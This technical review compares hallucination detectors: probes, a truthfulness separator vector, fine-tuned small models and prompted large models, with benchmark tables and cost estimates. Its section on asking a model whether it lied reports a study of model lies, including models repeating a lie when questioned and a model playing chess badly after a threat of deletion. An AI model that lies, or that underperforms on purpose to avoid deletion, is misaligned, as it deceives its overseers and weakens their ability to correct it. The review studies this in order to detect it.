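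Neither study trained a hallucination detector, and the fine-tuning method probably matters. A LoRA probe starts with a new output layer, as in the image experiments. But a model fine-tuned to write "True" or "False" starts with its existing vectors for those words. It often does better than chance before any training, so fine-tuning should distort its features less.

So far, detectors have not shown the pattern the theory predicts. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes had a higher AUROC than their linear probes on medical conversations and mathematics, which were both absent from the training data. When Qin and colleagues moved from LongFact to biographies, the probe lost more accuracy than the fine-tuned model. Low-rank adapters may limit the distortion, or these tests may have been too similar to the training data to reveal it. Training the probe first is still worth trying, because it takes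 little compute and the model will need an output layer anyway.

### Detectors from 32 to 1,000 labels

The most striking result with few labels comes from Park and colleagues. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector is a list of 4,096 numbers that they add to the hidden state of every token at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers keep their original weights but now process a shifted input. Training chooses the vector so that truthful and hallucinated answers end up in two separate clusters at the final layer. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the last token's final hidden state scaled to length 1, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_T$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_H$ are the centres of the truthful and hallucinated clusters, then

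$$P(\text{truthful}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_T\cdot\mathbf{r}}}{e^{\kappa\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_T\cdot\mathbf{r}} + e^{\kappa\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_H\cdot\mathbf{r}}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how sharply the score changes between clusters.

This method changes the activations as well as reading them, so it is not quite a probe. But the model writes its answer before the vector is added, so the vector does not affect the text.

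Training has two stages. The first uses only the labelled answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. In the second, the detector assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers, keeping the share of hallucinations the same as in the labelled set. It then adds the 128 most confidently labelled answers to the training data and trains again. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of SAPLMA, a small network trained on frozen hidden states.

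| Detector for Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Separator vector, 32 or 64 labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Separator vector, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

With 32 labels, the vector nearly matched its own fully supervised result on TruthfulQA. However, full supervision used only about 500 labels, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions and Park and colleagues set aside a quarter for testing and 100 for validation. The validation questions also needed labels, so a team copying the method would have to label about 130 answers. The first stage alone reached 0.809, and the unlabelled answers accounted for the rest of the final score.

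With about 200 test questions, an AUROC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the difference between 0.842 and 0.855 could easily be chance. The lead over SAPLMA is larger and appears on all four datasets, although it is negligible on TriviaQA.

Park and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with the same two-stage procedure. Despite having few labels to train 3.4 million parameters, LoRA reached 0.836 on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the vector's 0.842. On TriviaQA the vector led LoRA by 0.020 for the Llama model and 0.038 for Qwen-2.5-7B. LoReFT, which also adjusts hidden states, had only 32,000 parameters but reached just 0.775 on TruthfulQA. What training adjusts therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

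Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025), in *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, tested probes on source-based detection with 50 to 1,000 labelled examples, holding back a fifth for validation. They passed each question, source and answer through a frozen model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then collected the hidden states from a middle layer and the "lookback ratio", which compares the model's attention to the source with its attention to the text of the answer. They often compressed each of these two kinds of features to 30 numbers, which greatly reduces the risk of overfitting.

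They then compared ordinary classifiers on these features. Averaged over three datasets, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.783, logistic regression 0.773 and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, 0.765. TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify small tables of data, takes the labelled examples as part of its input and needs no further training. A more conventional probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state, scored 0.746. These averages are higher than those of any single set of features, so they seem to reflect the best features for each case, which would favour the first three classifiers because they had several sets available. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, scored only 0.010 below TabPFN.

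The next table shows how AUROC changed with the number of labels and includes two prompted GPT-4o detectors for comparison. RAGAS is a more elaborate set of prompts for checking an answer against its source.

| Labelled examples | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
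| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | not tested |
| None, GPT-4o | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| None, GPT-4o with RAGAS | 0.821 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

Belikova and colleagues conclude that 250 examples are enough to compete with strong commercial models. With that many, their probes were competitive with a plain GPT-4o prompt on two of the three datasets. On EManual, a set of questions about product manuals, the probes scored far below RAGAS even with 1,000 examples. People labelled RAGTruth, but GPT-4 labelled EManual and ExpertQA, which may have favoured the GPT-4o detectors on those two datasets. The study includes no fine-tuned model, so it shows that probes can learn from 250 labels but not that fine-tuning would have done worse.

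### When training the layers below still helps

Obeso and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against leaving the model frozen. They trained linear probes and LoRA probes for five models, and the LoRA probe had the higher AUROC on LongFact for all five.

| Model | Labelled responses | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 25,000 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 25,000 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
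| Gemma-2-9B | 2,000 | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2,000 | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,000 | 0.848 | 0.889 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference meant catching 68% of hallucinated items instead of 59%, with each probe's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items. The adapters' lead was at least as large, at 0.04 to 0.06, for the three models with only 2,000 responses, whereas overfitting should have shrunk or erased it.

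However, a long answer full of names, dates and citations might contain ten or more labelled items, so the 2,000 responses probably gave these probes tens of thousands of labels to train on. A team with 500 short answers would have far fewer labels, and these experiments don't show whether adapters would still help.

The linear probes may also have been attached at the wrong layer. Obeso and colleagues attached both kinds of probe about 95% of the way up the model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tried every layer of three smaller models and found that linear probes worked best between about 40% and 80% of the way up. Park and colleagues likewise got their best results by adding their vector in the early to middle layers. Information about errors may fade or become harder to extract near the output, where the model is preparing its next token. Adapters can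 bring that information up to the probe, but a linear probe at a better layer might recover some of it without them. A fair comparison would attach each kind of probe at its own best layer.

The probes' lead over yes/no answers is much larger than the difference between the two kinds of probe. On long answers, the two Llama models' yes/no verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning barely helped. Measuring how improbable each name or date was when the model wrote it gave 0.71 to 0.76 with no training. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first test judged sentences and the second judged single items. Still, they suggest that there is a usable signal when the model writes an answer, and that much of it is missing from the later verdict.

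A probe can detect a model's uncertainty while the model is writing a date, but that uncertainty may be hard to recover afterwards because the finished text doesn't show it. Several years of birth may be almost equally probable before the model picks one, but the text then contains only "2002", just as it would if the model had given that year a high probability. The stored keys and values for those tokens may still contain the uncertainty, but pretraining may have done little to teach the model to use it when answering "Yes" or "No".

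The training loss also helps the probe to find the right place. At first, Obeso and colleagues trained it on the label of every token. They then shifted gradually to a loss that looks only at the highest-scoring token in each labelled item:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

Here BCE is binary cross-entropy, $i$ runs over tokens and $s$ over labelled items, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled item and 1 for the rest. The second term lets a single high-scoring token account for a whole hallucinated item.

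The probes also had many more labels than the yes/no model, which was trained on 10,000 sentences, so some of their lead may come from more supervision rather than from where the score is computed. Training a probe on the same 10,000 sentences, with one label each, would separate the two explanations.

### When the activations change or are out of reach

A probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model through an API usually don't provide. A team can instead run the finished text through an open model and attach the probe there, as Belikova and colleagues did. This requires a second pass over the text and loses any information that only the generator's activations contained. The loss may be small, since Obeso and colleagues' probes did nearly as well on other models' answers as on answers from the model they were attached to.

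Fine-tuning the generator also changes its activations, even when the purpose is unrelated to detection. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer questions and trained new linear probes on the fine-tuned models. The table shows the probes' AUROC before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Generator | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
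| Mistral-7B | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.781 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.736 → 0.741 |

Probes got worse on NQ-Open for all three models and better on TriviaQA, though only slightly for Mistral and Qwen. On SQuAD, where the model has a passage to read, the results varied by model. Two other forms of low-rank fine-tuning had similarly mixed results. Some of the changes may be noise, because Hu and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the probes. The fine-tuned models also gave different answers, so the probes had different errors to detect.

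Methods that compare several sampled answers improved much more consistently after fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral-7B scored 0.867 before fine-tuning, well above SelfCheckGPT's 0.797. Afterwards, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.900, while the probe was almost unchanged at 0.868. Hu and colleagues link this improvement to the fine-tuned models' answers varying less in length, rather than to any clearer sign of correctness in the hidden states. For a generator already fine-tuned on short factual questions, sampling ten answers may therefore work better than a probe. It needs no training labels, but takes much more computation.

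These probes were retrained after each change to the generator. An old probe might do worse, because its weights were fitted to hidden states that the model no longer produces. The old labels remain valid, since they describe the text. A team that updates its generator can therefore run the old labelled responses through the new version and retrain the probe on the resulting hidden states. If the probe uses hidden states from a separate frozen model, those states stay the same for a given text, but the team should still check the probe on some of the new generator's answers.

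## When does prompting a larger model beat fine-tuning a small one?

A large prompted model tends to beat a small fine-tuned one when the small model's training data differs from the text it has to check, or when the check needs knowledge the small model lacks. With many thousands of matching labels, the small model usually does at least as well and costs much less per check. Most comparisons so far held the model fixed and changed the method, but in practice a team often has to choose between a small model it can train and a large one it can only use through an API.

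### RAGTruth in 2024 and 2026

The best-known result in favour of small models comes from Niu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 15,000 labelled RAGTruth responses. On the 2,700 test responses, it had an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. At finding the hallucinated passages, the fine-tuned model scored 52.7% and GPT-4-turbo 28.3%. The result seems reliable, since *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retrained the same model and got a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.5%, which give an F1 of 79.6%.

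GPT-4-turbo raised too many false alarms. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated responses, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct. Judging from the retrained model's figures, about 943 of the 2,700 test responses contain a hallucination, so GPT-4-turbo must have flagged nearly 2,000 responses, including about 60% of the grounded ones. The fine-tuned model flagged about 13% of the grounded responses and missed a fifth of the hallucinated ones.

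Some of those false alarms may have occurred because the model had too little information about how strict the annotators were. RAGTruth has rules that a reader would not guess. For example, if a business record leaves the outdoor seating field empty, a response that says there is no outdoor seating counts as hallucinated. Niu and colleagues included this rule in their prompts, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples also learns the annotators' many small, unwritten judgements.

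Large models have since improved on this test. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran several on the same test responses in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They average the scores for RAGTruth's three tasks, whereas the 78.7% above pools all the responses, so the table averages the 2024 results across the three tasks too. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
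| GPT-4-turbo, prompted (2024) | 43.0 | 96.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned (2024) | 70.3 | 74.1 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 53.6 | 90.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 68.3 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to reason first | 63.8 | 87.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 77.4 | 78.9 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o beats the fine-tuned model of 2024. But small models have improved too, and a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters still leads GPT-4o by 4.4 points, down from 14.6 points in 2024.

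Reasoning helped GPT-4o mainly by removing false alarms. A model that has to answer at once may flag anything that looks unfamiliar, while one that reasons first can look for a supporting sentence and drop the flag if it finds one. Small models don't get this benefit automatically. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on its own explanations, keeping only those that found every labelled error, its F1 was 67.4%, well below the 78.9% from training on labels alone. Several rounds of reinforcement learning raised the F1 to 74.3%.

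Prompting a large model and fine-tuning a small one perform about equally well on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 source-based test sets. Yang and colleagues list an average F1 of 86.1% for a prompted GPT-5.2 and 86.4% for FaithLens, a fine-tuned detector with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 scores higher on seven of the 11 sets, but one set of meeting summaries, where it scores 79.8% and FaithLens scores 87.2%, lowers its average. Newer large models are now available, so these figures may underestimate what prompting can do.

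### When the training data comes from elsewhere

A prompted model isn't trained on a detection dataset, which is an advantage when the available labels come from another kind of text. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on assistants that use software tools. A tool might return a weather forecast or a list of flights, which the assistant then uses to answer the user. The answer can contradict the tool's output, add unsupported details, leave out something the user asked for, or offer an action, such as booking a table, that none of the tools can perform.

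The dataset has 37,135 training examples and 11,606 test examples. Ivanov and colleagues compared prompted models with small models fine-tuned on this data or on other hallucination datasets. The last column is stricter than the one before it because a flagged passage counts only if it closely matches the labelled one.

| Detector | Training data | F1, whole responses | F1, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
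| GPT-4o | none | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | none | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 95.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | HAD | 65.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | synthetic errors in other tool conversations | 56.0 | 47.3 |

A 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on labels from the same dataset easily beat all three prompted models. When it was trained on labels from other datasets, it scored at least 18 points below them at finding the right passage, and even training on other tool conversations didn't help much. However, the RAGTruth-trained model beat the prompted ones by 6 points or more at judging whole responses, so labels from another dataset may be good enough for a team that only needs to know which answers to review.

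The 95.4% probably overstates what matching labels can achieve, because many of the test errors came from the same editing procedures as the training errors. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the answers offering an impossible action ended with a question beginning "Would you like". They rewrote those endings and removed a clue in the length of the answers, but a trained model could still be using clues that nobody has noticed.

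The prompt may also have hurt the large models' performance. It grouped invented names and dates with the impossible actions, whereas the dataset's definitions put unsupported facts in a different category. It also described unrequested offers of help as errors, although some of the correct answers contain them. A fine-tuned model learns what the labels mean from examples, even if the instructions describe them badly.

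Chen and colleagues found a smaller difference on questions about supplied documents. They compared a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned separately for each dataset. On RAGTruth's questions, Mistral had an F1 of 0.671 and Claude 0.617. On TRIVIA+, their own dataset, Claude scored 0.694 and Mistral 0.663, although Mistral's threshold was chosen to maximise its F1.

Document length explains much of Claude's lead. Mistral scored slightly higher than Claude on sources under 1,000 characters (0.725 against 0.712), but on sources over 5,000 characters it fell to 0.504, while Claude fell only to 0.621. A detector for long contracts or medical records needs a model that can find one relevant sentence among hundreds, and a few thousand labels may not teach a small model to do that.

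### With a thousand labels

RAGTruth and ToolHACE have far more training examples than most teams could afford to label. The 2024 hallucination task at SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, is closer to what a small labelling budget allows. Detectors judged short definitions, translations and paraphrases against a reference text. The organisers provided about 1,000 labelled validation examples and two tests of 1,500 examples each. For one test, they told entrants which model had written each output.

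In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small encoder that was already a hallucination detector, trained on data about whether one text supports another. They fine-tuned it on those 1,000 examples. In *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Allen, Polat and Groth (2024) instead prompted GPT-4 for 20 verdicts on each example and took the majority.

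| Accuracy | Writer unknown | Writer known |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, a prompted Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Encoder fine-tuned on 1,000 labels | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 82.9% | 80.2% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so GPT-4's lead over the small encoder is convincing in the first test but small enough in the second that it could be chance. A thousand labels were enough for the encoder to easily beat the prompted 7-billion-parameter model, as GPT-4 also did.

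Neither system was near 100%, but a better detector can't do much about examples on which people disagree. Five people labelled each example. On the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 92.9% of the time when all five gave the same label and 62.1% of the time when they split three to two.

### When the detector needs knowledge

Size should matter most in closed-book detection. In the 2025 competition, detectors had to mark the false parts of answers in 14 languages. In *FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Tufa, Hassan and colleagues (2025) tried both prompting GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuning an encoder called XLM-R. The score is the number of characters both flagged by the detector and labelled as false, divided by the number flagged or labelled. The table shows the average score over the 14 languages.

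| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown the question and answer | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after first answering the question itself | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given an answer from a web search | 57% |

The large gain from answering first suggests that GPT-4o-mini often had the relevant fact but didn't use it when asked only to find mistakes. Search added less, perhaps because the model could already answer many of the questions. Another entry, *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), used several prompted models as a team of annotators and also found that supplying relevant knowledge was important.

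But the comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because the encoder saw only the answer, and an answer like "1958" can't be judged without the question. The quality of the training labels is also unclear, since *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the validation set as the part with annotated labels, and that set had only about 50 examples per language. The encoder still had the best score of the four methods in Chinese, at 43.8%, but it scored 4.1% in English.

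A fairer comparison would use a small language model fine-tuned on the question and answer together. That model would probably still do poorly on obscure facts, as Xu and colleagues' detector did.

### Asking a model whether it lied

In the lie-detection study by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models performed close to chance. Qwen3-235B therefore did better without fine-tuning than the fine-tuned Gemma models did even on familiar types of lie, where they reached 0.95.

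The wording of the question also mattered. Hopkins and colleagues got better results at every model size when they gave the model a transcript and asked whether the assistant in it was lying than when they asked "Did you lie?" They suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about itself, and they observed that models sometimes repeated the lie when asked within the conversation.

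However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the third person, because the answer format also changed. The simplest question about the model itself allowed only a single letter as the answer. Both questions about "the assistant" let the model explain its judgement and then give a score from 1 to 100, which allows a finer ranking. Reasoning can't account for every difference, though, because one version of the "Did you lie?" prompt also allowed it.

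The figure of 0.98 to 0.99 should also be treated with some caution. Each model judged its own lies, so Qwen and Gemma had different tests. GPT-5 assigned the labels using definitions of lying that also appeared in several of the prompts, and a large model given the same definitions may simply agree with GPT-5. Lies are also often easier to spot in a transcript than hallucinations. A capable reader can work out why a model plays chess badly after a threat of deletion, but there is no such motive behind a wrong date in a biography.

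### Where prompting falls short

Prompted models do much worse on ordinary conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) took 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers, and found hallucinations by hand in 251 of the 800 answers. They then prompted six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to find these hallucinations without examples or search.

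Of the six models, Gemma-3-27B caught 72% of the hallucinations and Qwen3-32B caught 65%, while the other four caught between 28% and 50%. Qwen3-32B had the best F1, at 63.9%, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. The larger Llama-3.3-70B caught only 46%, so size alone did not determine the ranking. Majority votes among several models never beat the best single model, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

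These scores look less poor beside the average F1 of 73.8% that Ren and colleagues found when they compared pairs of their three annotators, treating one person's labels as correct. They also defined hallucination broadly. A third of the hallucinations were answers that conflicted with the request, such as a general description of a drug in reply to a question about how to make it, and such an answer can be entirely true. Ren and colleagues tested no fine-tuned detector, so their results show that prompting mid-sized models is unreliable, but not that fine-tuning would do better.

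The prompt can matter as much as the model. Allen and colleagues removed parts of their prompt one at a time, using GPT-3.5 to save money. Removing the definition of hallucination noticeably lowered accuracy, while removing the descriptions of the task and the model's role made little difference. Removing the solved examples raised accuracy, but GPT-4 rather than people had labelled them, so the result may show only that unchecked examples do harm.

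Other results on adding examples to prompts are mixed. Chen and colleagues raised Claude's F1 on RAGTruth from 0.617 to 0.628 by adding three examples it had previously misjudged. When they ran this prompt through an automatic prompt optimizer, F1 fell to 0.538 because the new version flagged far too much. On ToolHACE, five examples barely affected GPT-4o but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's F1 on whole responses from 64.5% to 55.3%. Ivanov and colleagues describe a sharp drop for every model in finding hallucinated passages, but the changes they report are 2 points or less.

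A specific question can work better than a generic one. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model trained to give calibrated decisions, and on RAGTruth its AUROC was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one about faithfulness to the source. On two other source-based benchmarks, the best generic and specific questions scored within 0.03 of each other. A team can't tell in advance whether a specific question will help on its own data, so it needs some labelled examples to choose a prompt, even if it doesn't fine-tune. A couple of hundred may be enough to rule out a bad prompt.

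### The cost of a million checks a day

For a prompted model, the daily cost is

$$N\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written per check, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. In RAGTruth, the average source has 381 words and the average response 131. With instructions, that comes to roughly 900 tokens.

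API prices differ widely between models and change often, so the example uses round numbers rather than any company's prices. Suppose a large model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, takes a second to start answering, and writes 100 tokens a second. Suppose also that a verdict alone takes 5 tokens and reasoning adds 300.

For the small models, suppose a rented GPU costs $2.50 an hour and runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 10,000 tokens a second. A million checks a day averages about 12 a second. If peak traffic is three times that, the 8-billion-parameter model needs four GPUs. An encoder with 400 million parameters needs about a twentieth of the computation, so one GPU is more than enough.

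| Detector | Cost per day | If API prices fall tenfold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, verdict only | $1,850 | $185 | about 1 second |
| Large model, reasoning first | $4,850 | $485 | about 4 seconds |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | $240 | $240 | a fraction of a second |
| Fine-tuned encoder | $60 | $60 | a fraction of a second |

The encoder's low cost is realistic. Grigoriadou and colleagues trained theirs in 92 seconds on a single T4, an old, inexpensive GPU, and classifying the test data took 46 seconds. Even if the test data contained only 1,500 examples, a million would take about eight and a half hours, although those texts were much shorter than RAGTruth's. Allen and colleagues spent about $500 on API charges for their experiments in early 2024.

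Fine-tuning also has an upfront cost, mostly for labels. Niu and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour. If two people each spend five minutes on a response, 5,000 labelled responses cost about $21,000. At a million checks a day, the savings from using the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the large one would cover that in about 13 days if the large model gave only verdicts, and in under five days if it also wrote out its reasoning.

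Prompting a large model costs less at low volume. Renting one GPU to run a small model costs $60 a day even if it is mostly idle, which would pay for about 32,000 bare verdicts from the large model. A team that runs fewer checks than that each day would save money by prompting, even before counting the cost of labels. A small model may still be worth the extra cost if delay matters, for example because a user is waiting for the answer.

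Prompting becomes a better choice as API prices fall. After a tenfold drop, getting verdicts without reasoning from the large model would cost less than running the 8-billion-parameter model, so there would be no savings to cover the $21,000 spent on labels. If the large model also produced reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 85 days to save that amount. The encoder would still be the cheapest to run, and cheaper or faster GPUs would lower the cost of both small models.

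Cheaper large models also make fine-tuning cheaper, because they can label the training data. At the prices assumed here, a large model could reason about and label 5,000 responses for about $24. This can work well. FaithLens was first trained on outputs from DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, and after further training it scored 86.4% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 84.4% for DeepSeek itself.
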